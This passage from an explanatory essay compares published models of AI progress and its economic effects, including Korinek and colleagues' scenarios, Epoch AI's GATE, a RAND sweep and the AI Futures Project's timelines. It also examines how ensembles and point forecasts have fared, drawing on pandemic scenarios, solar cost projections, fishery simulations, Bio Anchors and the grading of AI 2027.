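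A signpost can also test the equation. If the drivers don't change, the share should be 36% in a year, or 33% if it has a ceiling of 60% and 30% if the ceiling is 40%. But if prices fall more slowly that year, a low reading could mean either that customers respond to price or that the service is running out of new customers to win. A faster fall in prices could revive growth only if customers respond to price. To help tell the two explanations apart, the company could ask people who don't use the service this month whether a lower price would change their minds.

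## Four models of AI progress and its economic effects

The company's choice depended on whether the chance of early arrival was above or below 30%. Published models of AI could help with choices like that, but a reader has to know what their builders observed, what they assumed, what they varied and how they want the results read. Four models released since the start of 2025 differ in all these respects. Three calculate economic growth from AI progress, and the fourth calculates dates for AI milestones.

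### Three versions of the American economy

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, follow the US economy to the start of 2030. Their paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic. In the model, all work consists of tasks, and three inputs determine how much AI adds to productivity: the share m of the economy's tasks that AI affects, the share d of the occasions on which people actually use it for those tasks, and the gain a from each use, in logarithms. To a first approximation,

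rise in productivity = 0.6 × m × d × a

where 0.6 is the share of national income that goes to workers. Productivity here means output from a fixed amount of labour and capital. In the middle scenario the rise is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%. GDP rises by more, 8.3%, because businesses need computers and other equipment to take over the work. The capital stock ends up 13.8% larger than it would have been without AI, which accounts for roughly 5 points of the GDP gain.

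When AI automates a task, the whole wage bill for that task moves to the owners of capital, however small the saving. The workers who lose those tasks are in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which make up 62.4% of employment. Their wages fall too slowly to keep everyone in work, so employers lay some of them off. People who look for a job in another kind of occupation are at a disadvantage.

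| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects (m) | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use of AI on those tasks (d) | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per use, in logs (a) | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of job search in the other group of occupations | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
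| Share of their staff shortfall that other employers advertise each month | | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| **Result:** GDP, compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| **Result:** workers' share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| **Result:** unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The observed inputs vary in quality. Government surveys supply the size of the two groups of occupations and the rate at which people move between them. The 14% comes from records of how people use Anthropic's own model, Claude, with assistance to a worker counted half as much as automation. The 10% is a judgment by Korinek and colleagues, who chose a figure below the 18% of US firms that used AI in late 2025 because those firms use it for few tasks and only some of the time. Even the present gain per use differs between scenarios, from 0.30, which means a worker gets 35% more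 done, to 0.45. An estimate from conversations with Claude puts it at 1.6, which means a worker gets about five times as much done.

All three scenarios pass through the same 14% and 10% in mid-2026, so past data can't distinguish them. Korinek and colleagues expect new data to show which one is under way. Their growth curves imply that AI now handles 1.4% of all work (14% of 10%), and that by mid-2027 it would handle 1.9% in the modest scenario, 2.8% in the substantial one and 4.5% in the extreme one. Those gaps are wide enough to help tell the scenarios apart, but only with a better measure of use than the one behind the 10%.

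### Whether three settings make a sweep

Seven inputs change together across the three settings, so the runs lie along a single path through a seven-dimensional space and are not a sweep. Taking three values for each input would make 2,187 combinations.

The paper describes one run off that path. AI's reach, use and gain keep their substantial values, while automation, new tasks and job search take their extreme ones, and investors are slow to supply capital. GDP still rises by 7.2%, but labour income falls by 4.3% of GDP, which is about 7% of what workers would otherwise have earned. Total labour income rises slightly in all three main scenarios, so those alone don't show that workers as a group can lose.

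Korinek and colleagues also reran the model for two parameters that they had neither measured nor varied between scenarios, changing one at a time. The first is the elasticity of capital supply, which they set at 3, meaning that a 1% rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3%. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.2% below its path without AI if the elasticity is 1, and 30.1% above if supply is unlimited. The second is how slowly cognitive wages adjust. These wages end up 42% lower if they adjust at once, with 2.6% of cognitive workers unemployed, and 2.8% higher if they barely adjust, with 24% unemployed. GDP changes much less across the wage-adjustment runs, from 37% above its path without AI to 29% above, so which parameter matters depends on whether the reader cares about output, pay or jobs.

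They set a third assumed number, how easily the economy can substitute one task for another, at 0.5. They did not publish reruns with other values, although estimates range from below 1 to above 1. By their approximate formulas, raising the number to 1 would add less than half a percentage point to the GDP gain in the substantial scenario, so the omission matters little there.

The paper calls its scenarios "not predictions" and attaches no probabilities to them. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page where readers can enter their own inputs, reports that some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario (32%) was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one (1.6%) understated what the data already show.

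### Inputs from a public survey

The paper's closest equivalent to a sweep takes its inputs from a public opinion survey. In August 2026, the polling firm Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. It also asked how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. Korinek and colleagues converted the answers into five parameters and ran the model once for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question about 2030. The median GDP gain was 8.6%, and the middle half of the runs ranged from 3% to 19%.

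A person who expects very capable AI may also expect long job searches. Running each person's answers together keeps such links, which drawing each parameter separately would lose. It also turns a vague disagreement about AI into a disagreement about GDP, which nobody had asked the respondents to forecast.

The inputs depend heavily on how the survey questions are worded, though. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, which converts to 71% of cognitive work and m = 0.44. When the survey asked workers in cognitive occupations about their own jobs, the median answer was that AI would be able to do tasks that take up 27% of their hours. That would make m about 0.17, below even the modest scenario. With the other median answers unchanged, the productivity gain would drop from about 5% to under 2%.

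The question about time savings concerned tasks that suit *today's* AI, but the answers set the gain for 2030. The runs excluded anyone who chose "not sure" for a whole item, so the ensemble leaves out many of the people who were most uncertain. The weights make the sample resemble the adult population, but they don't account for whose answers are more accurate. Anthropic reports that around 10% of respondents hold views in line with the extreme scenario, a figure that a reader could easily mistake for a 10% chance of that scenario.

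### GATE: a model for other people to sweep

*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's model of the world economy, which is built around a feedback loop. Investment buys computing power and better algorithms, these allow AI to automate more tasks, automation raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more investment. An idealised planner chooses the investment that gives people the most valuable consumption over time.

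A simple curve links computing to automation, in a tradition that includes Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report. The share of tasks that AI can automate starts low, then rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute until it reaches 100% at some amount T. One parameter sets T, and another sets how many factors of ten below T the rise begins. Neither has been observed, since nobody has automated all tasks.

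The observed inputs are mostly starting values, such as world output of about $110 trillion and $200 billion a year of investment in computing. Users can change most of the others within published ranges, and some of those ranges are enormous. One parameter, ρ, sets how far the tasks that people still do hold back the rest. Suppose AI supplied unlimited labour for a third of all tasks while the labour on the others stayed the same. The combined output of all tasks would then be multiplied by (2/3)^(1/ρ):

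| ρ | Combined output of all tasks |
|---|---|
| −5 (one end of the range) | 1.08 times as large |
| −0.65 (default) | 1.9 times |
| −0.2 (other end) | 7.6 times |

The default value comes from studies of how easily the economy substitutes capital for labour, so applying it to substitution between tasks is an extrapolation.

*GATE* also sets a range for the most that better algorithms could ever multiply the value of a computation, from a factor of 50 to a factor of 100 million. It calls this limit "highly speculative" and offers three rough arguments for its size. An image-recognition example suggests 10 billion, a comparison with the human brain suggests a trillion, and extending past progress suggests 10,000. The first two are above the top of the range. The default is unclear, since the parameter table gives 10,000 and the explanation gives 100,000.

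The model's sandbox offers preset inputs, including one set with parameters at their 5th percentiles and one with parameters at their 95th. These presets can mislead because they can produce results far more extreme than the 5th and 95th percentiles of the outcome. For example, suppose ten independent inputs have equal, normally distributed effects that add up. The 95th percentile of the outcome is then 1.6 standard deviations above the average, but a run with all ten inputs at their 95th percentiles is 5.2 standard deviations above it.

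In an optional extension, the planner is uncertain how far automation will go. It considers several curves that are identical at first, but all except one flatten out before full automation. This builds equifinality into the model, because the planner can't tell the curves apart until they separate. Suppose the planner gives a 50% chance to full automation, 30% to a halt at 40% of tasks and 20% to a halt at 70%. Once AI has automated more than 40% of tasks, the planner rules out the first halt, and the chance of full automation rises to 50/70, or 71%.

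But the true curve always leads to full automation, because *GATE* is meant for studying that transition. The planner's doubts affect only how much the economy invests on the way, so users can't use this feature to study what happens if AI stalls at 40% of tasks.

In its documentation, Epoch AI describes the model's results as "conditional forecasts" that depend on the specification and parameter values, not as its own forecasts. It recommends the model for broad patterns and considers the numbers much less reliable. It also warns that the search for the best investment plan can fail for some parameter values, and suggests changing the inputs slightly to see whether a strange result persists. This check is essential in a sweep, because a failed search could otherwise be mistaken for an extreme economic outcome.

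*GATE* ends by encouraging other researchers to run parameter sweeps. Epoch AI's publication is therefore better described as a tool for building an ensemble. Its users choose the ranges and weights and interpret the results.

### Tool World and Agent World

The RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025) runs a parameter sweep and compares two futures from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI systems can replace workers and researchers, and companies can make as many copies as their computers will run. The report uses a type of growth model in which growth comes from new ideas and researchers produce those ideas. Population limits the number of human researchers, while computing power limits the number of AI researchers.

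Sytsma calibrated the model and then drew the parameters at random for each run, a method called *Monte Carlo simulation*. Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, and by a median of 2.6. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs, only when the AI agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

The other 98% is weak evidence that agents would bring faster growth. As Sytsma acknowledges, the result is unsurprising, because the model ties Tool World to human population growth but not Agent World. Agent World also assumes that researchers have solved the safety problems of advanced AI and that the transition costs little.

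The average hides wide variation between runs. The report describes Agent World's economy in 2045 as about three, 3.6 and nearly four times as large as Tool World's. But the average advantage of 3.8 points a year compounds to only 2.1 times over 20 years, and the median advantage to 1.7 times. The difference is probably due to a few runs with explosive growth, which pull up the average size. For example, if Agent World has no advantage in one run and 7.6 points a year in another, its average advantage is 3.8 points, but its economy ends up 1 and 4.3 times as large as Tool World's, which averages 2.7. In some of the actual runs, Agent World's economy is larger by several orders of magnitude.

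To find what caused that spread, Sytsma used a *regression tree*, which repeatedly splits the runs at the parameter value that best separates large growth advantages from small ones. The most important factors were the number of AI agents that a given amount of computing power can run and the rate of investment in computing. In economies where AI agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce, the advantage reached 25 points a year or more by 2045. Partial replacement brought much smaller gains. An analyst can therefore track the share of research that AI does without people, whether or not she trusts the average.

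Sytsma says that the two worlds are boundaries, not predictions. But Sytsma also claims that the report's simulations provide a "comprehensive assessment of plausible economic futures", which is more than a sweep of one set of equations can provide.

### Dates from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes probability distributions over the dates when AI might reach certain milestones. In the version that accompanied the scenario in April 2025, the main milestone was a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the programming work of an AI company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. One of the two forecasting methods began with measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR summarises an AI's ability as a *time horizon*, which is the length of task the AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would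 take a skilled person.

The forecasters needed to know how fast the horizon would keep doubling, how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need, and how much AI would speed up AI research along the way. They chose a distribution for each unknown, largely by judgment, and ran the simulation many times. The simulated arrival dates for a superhuman coder formed a smooth curve with a peak.

In some runs the horizon grew faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, n doublings take

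10D(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

months. This never exceeds 10D, so the horizon becomes infinite at a fixed date. Suppose D is 5 months and the goal is a horizon of 10,000 minutes, about one working month.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Time if every doubling takes 5 months | Time if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9.4 | 47 months | 31 months |
| 15 seconds | 15.3 | 76 months | 40 months |
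| 1 millisecond | 29.2 | 146 months | 48 months |

On the faster curve, an AI that could do only a millisecond of work today would still reach a working month in four years. The starting measurement is the best-observed number in the model, but it has little effect on the forecast.

This was a central complaint in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which the pseudonymous blogger titotal published in June 2025. The critique also extended the curve backwards and found that it matched METR's record poorly. If each doubling takes less time than the last, earlier ones must have been slower. In the example above, where each takes 10% less time, the ten doublings before today would have taken 93 months instead of 50. The assumed speed-up of research bent the other curves upwards too, so even the runs labelled exponential grew faster than exponentially.

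Under the heading "six stories that fit the data", titotal then drew six curves through the same measurements, each with a different explanation of what was driving progress. The curves were similar over the measured period but diverged widely afterwards. The forecasters had included some of this uncertainty by mixing different kinds of growth, but they chose the weights themselves. The critique's objection was to people treating this model as rigorous research and basing life decisions on it, not to rough models in general.

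Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected errors. He defended faster-than-exponential growth on conceptual grounds. An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, and a horizon with a constant doubling time never becomes infinite. Going from one-month to two-month tasks may also require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. He also argued that people have to plan around some expectation of when powerful AI will arrive, whether or not anyone models it.

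The conceptual argument shows that growth must speed up at some point if AI is ever to handle tasks of any length. It doesn't show that the speed-up has begun or that 10% is the right rate, and those two assumptions determine the dates. Lifland is right that a plain exponential is also an assumption, which is a reason to publish the results for each kind of growth separately.

In December 2025 the group released a new model that tracks computing power, human research effort and the automation of research, and derives the horizon from them. It still allows each doubling to be easier than the last, but measures the difficulty in computation instead of months. The new model put the full automation of coding about three years later than the earlier one did. The group attributed most of the change to a lower estimate of an unobservable parameter, how much AI would speed up research before that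 point.

### Comparing the four

| Model | Observed | Assumed | Varied | How its builders want it read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues | Jobs data, current AI use | Future AI use, slow wages, supply of capital | Seven inputs together, three times; five in the survey runs | Scenarios without probabilities |
| *GATE* | Starting values for output and investment | Computing drives automation, which can reach 100% | Whatever the user chooses | Conditional forecasts |
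| Sytsma | Historical growth and research | Safe agents, cheap transition | Many parameters, in random draws | Boundaries |
| AI Futures Project | METR's time horizons | The kinds of growth and their weights | Many parameters, in random draws | Forecasts of dates |

Only the last model lets the company work out whether the chance of arrival within three years is above 30%, because it gives a distribution over dates. The three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues have no probabilities, so the company can't use them for this. Nothing that happens by 2030 could refute them either, whereas events can count against a distribution.

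The same format can make a guess look like a measurement. With the numbers in the table of horizons, a start at 15 minutes takes 47 months on the steady curve and 31 on the accelerating one. The chance of arrival within three years therefore equals the weight a forecaster gives the accelerating curve, so changing that weight from 40% to 20% changes the chance from 40% to 20%. Varying the doubling time as well, over ten thousand runs, would spread the dates into a smooth curve, but the chance of arrival within three years would still come mostly from the weight she chose. She can make this clear to readers by also reporting the dates for each kind of growth and the weight at which the company's decision would change.

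The economic models differ on how much AI will speed up the growth of ideas. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because research still depends on physical work and ideas take decades to build up. They say that their model can't produce explosive growth driven by research, and that its effect on innovation is probably a lower bound. In Sytsma's model, AI researchers are the main source of the largest growth advantages. No setting of the seven inputs in Korinek and colleagues' model would reproduce Sytsma's most extreme runs. *GATE* leaves out research in fields other than AI.

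The results are not directly comparable, and averaging them would be a mistake, since one model stops at 2030 and another runs to 2045. AI raises output in all three, but this is not reassuring because each model assumes that AI makes work cheaper or more plentiful. Their disagreement is more informative. It depends largely on how much research can speed up when AI does the thinking but experiments take as long as before. Laboratories that have automated part of their work could start to measure this, which would help show which set of equations deserves more trust.

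## How ensembles and point forecasts have performed

The best argument for publishing a single date or a probability is that events can prove it wrong. If a modeller forecasts that the share will reach 50% in 1.7 years and it takes 2.6, anyone can see that she missed by 0.9 years and ask why. Events can also show whether a forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated. An ensemble wide enough to contain every outcome can't miss, so its author never has to explain an error. A modeller whose forecast is conditional can also blame a miss on the conditions, since the future seldom matches them exactly.

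Critics can penalise a range for its width, so that a forecast doesn't score well just by covering almost every outcome. They can also rerun the model with the conditions that actually occurred, to see whether an error came from the model or from the conditions it assumed.

### Scoring ranges and conditional runs

Suppose a range runs from l to u and should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α. Its *interval score* is

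(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the range)

The distance is zero if the outcome lies inside the range. Lower scores are better. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each year between the outcome and the range adds 20 points. If the wait is 3 years, a range of 1.7 to 3.9 scores 2.2, a range of 0 to 100 scores 100, and a range of 1.6 to 1.8 scores 24.2.

The *weighted interval score* puts point forecasts and ensembles on the same scale by combining the error of the median with the scores of one or more ranges. With a single range and a median of m, it is

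[½ × |outcome − m| + (α/2) × interval score] / 1.5

For a point forecast, which is a range of zero width, the score equals the absolute error. If the wait is 3 years, a point forecast of 1.7 scores 1.3, while a 90% range of 1.7 to 3.9 with a median of 2.3 scores 0.31. If the wait is 1.7 years, the point forecast scores 0 and the range scores 0.27.

A sweep without probabilities has no median and no α, so these formulas don't apply to it. Critics can still count how often a modeller's ranges contain the outcome and compare the ranges' widths with a rival's. This test needs many ranges, because each one is a single trial.

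A modeller can check a conditional run by putting the real conditions into the model. The small model's range of 1.7 to 3.9 years assumed that prices would fall 2-fold a year. Suppose they fall 3-fold instead, and the share takes 3 years to reach 50%. That outcome is inside the published range, but with the actual price fall, the runs that match the record take only 1.7 to 2.5 years. The model has therefore failed, and comparing the outcome with the published range alone would miss this. The test is fair only if the modeller keeps the parameter values she had before anyone knew the outcome. She should also say in advance which surprises would void the forecast, because she can always find one afterwards.

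### Pandemic scenarios

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked research teams to run the same scenarios through their own models, and released 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. Each round had four scenarios, usually made by combining two levels of one uncertain factor with two levels of another, such as vaccine uptake and the contagiousness of a new variant. Between four and nine teams projected weekly cases, hospitalisations and deaths 12 to 52 weeks ahead. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) checked the scenarios' assumptions separately from the projections based on them.

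Data existed to check 19 of the uncertain factors. For 14 of these, the true value fell between the two scenario levels for most of the period, or at the end of it where the scenarios gave only a final figure. All five failures concerned vaccine uptake, which depends on people's choices, while the levels for variants and fading immunity bracketed most later estimates. The test doesn't penalize wide ranges, though, so teams could have passed it easily by setting the levels far apart.

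New variants were a bigger problem. In seven of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios hadn't anticipated became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. Howerton and colleagues excluded the weeks after such a variant passed half of national cases. For the remaining weeks, they scored only the scenarios closest to what had happened.

Even then, the hub's 95% ranges contained the outcome only about 79% of the time, compared with about 41% for the typical single model. The hub combined the models by averaging their probability distributions after trimming the extremes. Unlike averaging the experts' limits, this method preserves disagreement. The combination scored best in 19 of 42 comparisons and was among the top three in 39.

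The hub's weighted interval scores were 39% to 58% better than those of a simple model that holds case numbers constant, but 41% to 104% worse than those of a separate group's forecasts, which looked only four weeks ahead. The second comparison favored the short-range forecasters because they had newer data for most weeks, but it also favored the hub because the evaluators picked its closest scenarios after the event, while the forecasters had only one forecast each.

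The hub was weakest at predicting rises, when hospitals most need warning. Its median projection identified only 24% of them. In one round before the Delta wave, vaccine uptake and the new variant's contagiousness both fell within the range the scenarios covered, yet the projections missed the wave's timing and size. Howerton and colleagues suspect that vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast and that people changed their behaviour. Unless someone checks whether a scenario's main conditions held, a model failure like this can be mistaken for the result of a wrong assumption.

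The evaluation also found many successes that may have been luck. If the models were sound, the scenarios closest to reality should have given the best projections, but they did in only 24 of 42 comparisons. The evaluation is good evidence that combining models helps and that their stated ranges were too narrow. It can't show whether four scenarios served officials better than one forecast would have, because Howerton and colleagues didn't assess decisions.

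### Solar costs and 2,905 runs

In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams had produced them with models that combine energy, the economy and climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and every projection was below 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year.

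A cost that falls 2.6% a year is at 77% of its original level after ten years, and one that falls 6% a year is at 54%. The actual cost fell to about 20%. The ensemble was large, but its range was too narrow to include that outcome.

Many such models include a floor on costs and a limit on how fast people can install new equipment. Modellers added these limits because a cheaper technology spreads faster and so gets cheaper still, which can produce implausibly rapid growth in a model. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for the cost floors, and actual costs have repeatedly fallen below them. Varying policies or growth rates wouldn't have revealed the problem while the limits stayed in place.

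The fact that the world installed more solar power than the scenarios assumed doesn't by itself excuse the energy models' projections, though the modellers might reply that these were projections under stated conditions, not forecasts. In these models the amount installed depends partly on cost, so it is partly a result. Separating the error in installations from the error in cost would require rerunning the old models with the actual installations, which the comparison of yearly rates doesn't do.

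Way and colleagues ran this kind of test on their own method, which combines Wright's law with Farmer and Lafond's way of estimating forecast errors. For solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water), they estimated the parameters from data before a past date, then used actual later production to predict costs and compared the predictions with the real costs. For solar, wind and batteries, most real costs fell inside the 95% ranges. Forecasts for electrolysers did worse because the record was short and volatile. Earlier tests of the method, with about 6,000 forecasts across 50 technologies, found that errors matched the predicted sizes up to 20 years ahead.

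These tests show that the method can predict cost when production is known, but not that anyone could have predicted production. The choice of technologies may also make the method look better than it is, since by 2022 everyone knew that solar, wind and batteries had improved for decades. Most technologies don't improve like this, and a planner in 1990 would have had to guess which ones would.

The result doesn't show that ensembles are better in themselves. According to Way and colleagues, a single 2010 forecast that applied Wright's law, with no error range, came far closer to the 2020 cost of solar power than any of the energy models' projections. Those projections came from thousands of runs, but the models used worse equations.

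### When the better forecast leads to the worse decision

A forecast can score well and still lead to a bad decision. Suppose the true wait is 3.1 years, and the company with the three-year retraining threshold gets two forecasts. A forecast of 2.9 years leads it to retrain and waste $3 million. A forecast of 5 years leads it to wait, which is the right decision, even though the forecast's error is nearly ten times larger.

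*The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) uses simulated fisheries to show that the model with better forecasts can lead to worse decisions. In the first simulation, a manager wants to protect cormorants while also catching bass and herring. Five species interact, and the manager must choose between two simplified models without being able to count the herring. Model A predicts the numbers of bass and cormorants accurately, and Model B predicts them badly. But the best fishing plan under Model A achieves only 38% of the value achievable with the true model, while the best plan under Model B achieves nearly all of it.

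A second simulation, with one species, shows how this can happen. If early profits count no more than later ones, the best policy is to keep the stock at the size where it grows fastest and catch any surplus. Suppose the stock grows fastest at 50 tonnes. A model that doubles the growth rate at every stock size will forecast badly, but its growth rate still peaks at 50 tonnes, so it leads to the right policy. A model that gets most growth rates nearly right but puts the peak at 35 tonnes will forecast better but lead to overfishing. A manager who follows it sees the small stocks and poor catches it predicted, and has no reason to suspect that anything better was possible.

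Boettiger then let the manager update her confidence in each model as new data arrived, which made the results worse. Compared with using the best model throughout, the loss was 58% with two candidate models and 32% with 42 models.

The design of this last test exaggerates the danger. Boettiger gave the model with the best policy 99% of the initial weight, so the manager started with almost the right answer and had little to gain from learning. If she had started with 99% on the other model, refusing to learn would not have protected her. Boettiger accepts that such examples can't show how common the trap is. But they do refute the assumption that a more accurate forecast always leads to a better decision.

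An ensemble helps here only if it keeps models that lead to different actions. Minimax regret doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a modeller who first keeps only the models that forecast best may discard one that would lead to a better decision. Boettiger recommends considering a wider set of models and sometimes trying an action that isn't optimal under any of them. In the fishery, a temporary cut in the catch would let the stock grow to sizes at which the bad model's errors become visible.

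### Bio Anchors and the speed of algorithmic progress

Cotra's Bio Anchors report of 2020 estimated when AI might match human abilities by comparing the computation needed to train such a system with the computation companies could afford. Its central estimate was in the 2050s. Better algorithms reduce the computation that training requires, so the model needed a rate for this *algorithmic progress* as well as rates for spending and chip prices.

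*What Happened With Bio Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2026 review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, identifies the assumed rate of algorithmic progress as the main error. Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but later data from Epoch AI put the figure at 200%. The combined growth in useful computation was 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of that gap, and most of the rest comes from companies doing more computation than expected.

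Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this parameter than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image-recognition software, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for advanced AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built. Alexander attributes the error to the choice of task. The image task was easy, and later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks.

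A careful modeller might have swept halving times from 13 to 36 months, the range in the evidence that Cotra cited. That sweep would have missed what happened, because growth of 200% a year is a halving time of 7.6 months, well outside the range. For a crude calculation of the effect, suppose that useful computation has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude and that everything except algorithms contributes 2.8-fold growth a year.

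| Source of the rate | Halving time | Yearly gain from algorithms | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 32 months | 1.3-fold | 22 |
| Fastest estimate she cited | 13 months | 1.9-fold | 17 |
| Epoch AI's later figure | 7.6 months | 3-fold | 13 |

This is much simpler than Cotra's model, in which growth rates change over time, so the years matter less than the gaps between them. The sweep would have brought the early end forward by five years, and the later figure would have brought it forward another four. Astral Codex Ten similarly concludes, in a reply to a commenter, that rounding the source's figure up instead of down would still have given a date far too late.

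Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised the report for using single values for quantities such as algorithmic progress, which made its results too confident. A sweep would also have shown how much the date depended on a number drawn mostly from one study, and might have prompted someone to commission a second study. A modeller who knew that experts' ranges tend to be too narrow might also have extended her own ranges beyond the published estimates.

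Critics at the time argued mostly about the unobservable part of the model, the computation that human-level AI would need. Cotra used several guesses for this, including the computation in a human brain and in all of evolution. Alexander reports that dropping all but the most plausible guess barely changes the central date. The serious error was in a driver that researchers could measure, but for which Cotra had only a weak measurement.

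One commenter on the review doubted that a better input would have made the forecast accurate. The commenter suggested that if faster algorithmic progress had given a shockingly early date, social pressure might have led Cotra to adjust other inputs until the date looked reasonable. Alexander thinks this unlikely, since the other inputs were mostly accurate. Nobody can test the suggestion now, but it applies equally to a sweep, because a modeller can choose ranges that exclude embarrassing dates from the ensemble.

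The retrospective tests the inputs more than the forecast. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model, the forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander notes that 2030 fits current expectations, but that doesn't confirm it, and there is still no agreed date of arrival to score either forecast against.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* is easier to check because it contains many dated numbers. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), by the scenario's own writers, compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. For each number, it estimates how fast the world was moving relative to the scenario, so a pace of 50% means that a change took twice as long as predicted. It puts the overall pace at about 65%. In a July 2026 update, the AI Futures Project put it at about 75%.

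The February result depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the graders averaged within categories first and got 58% to 66%. Averaging the predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders' preference for categories is sensible because they are mainly unsure what a given amount of computing can achieve. But they chose the weights after seeing the results, and a sceptic could choose different ones.

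Concrete predictions can be graded individually. The leading AI company's revenue reached about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion, but the best score on a software-repair benchmark was only 74.5% by mid-2025 against a predicted 85%. METR's time horizon grew at 104% of the pace of a central run from the forecasting group's April 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve in the published graph, which contained an error. Whether the same measurement counts as a success or a clear miss depends on which run the grader uses, so modellers need to archive the exact runs behind their claims.

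Another low grade came partly from a revised starting point. AI Futures Project had overestimated how much AI was speeding up software research in early 2025. By the end of the year, its estimate had risen only to about what it had originally assumed for the start of the year. The group told a reader that this arguably made the grade too harsh, because real progress over the year had been significant. The grade combines an error about the present with an error about the rate of change, and forecasters need to correct the two separately.

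The scenario showed AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. If progress from April 2025 onward held at 65% of the scenario's pace, that period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. The graders expect growth in computing and staff to slow, so they think the 65% dates are too early and adjust the period to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

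Neither set of dates follows from the grades alone. The scenario's boldest claim is that AI will greatly accelerate AI research, and 2025 offered little chance to test it. Grading a year of predictions about revenue and benchmarks also can't distinguish between people who agree about the near future but disagree about what it means. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes this point about a survey of forecasters. Someone may expect human-level AI to take longer because she expects slower progress on benchmarks, or because she thinks benchmarks measure the wrong thing. Grading her benchmark predictions helps test the first reason but does little to test the second.

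The grading is still the best argument here for committing to numbers. Within a year, the group found errors in its graph, starting estimates and expected pace, and readers could see them. Modellers and readers can find an ensemble's errors in the same way if the modeller publishes what each run implies for next year.

### The comparison nobody has made

None of these tests compares a point forecast with an ensemble from the same model. The hub's evaluation compares different models with different data, and Way and colleagues compare different equations. Boettiger scores decisions, but in simulations where the choice is between models. The study of the UK lockdown produced both a forecast and a set of runs from closely related versions of one model, but the runs were made afterwards and scored on accuracy.

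In a proper test, experimenters would freeze a model at some date and randomly give planners either its best guess or its ensemble. All the planners would face the same decision, and the experimenters would later work out what each choice cost. The company's retraining decision shows why one case would not be enough. Suppose the price fall has slowed to 2-fold a year and the true value of b could be either of two numbers.

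| What the planner receives | Decision | Cost if b = 0.25 (wait of 2.4 years) | Cost if b = 0.45 (wait of 3.5 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First modeller's forecast, 2.2 years | Retrain | $3 million | $3 million |
| Second modeller's forecast, 3.1 years | Wait | $10 million | nothing |
| Ensemble, 1.7 to 3.9 years, with minimax regret | Retrain | $3 million | $3 million |

The ensemble looks better than the second forecast in one case and worse in the other, and it never beats the first. Its advantage, if any, is that the planner doesn't depend on which modeller she asks. This would show up only over many decisions. The result would also depend on the decision rule, so the experimenters would have to either set the rule beforehand or let planners read the ensemble in their own way and accept that some will pick the middle.

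The hub's archive would be a good place to start. It holds projections made in advance for dozens of places, and the hospitalisations that followed are on record. Experimenters could show hospital planners either the median or the full set of scenarios, ask how many beds to staff, and charge them for empty beds and for patients left without a bed. Howerton and colleagues raise, but leave open, the related question of whether planning around the most pessimistic projections would have sent too many resources to some places and too few to others.
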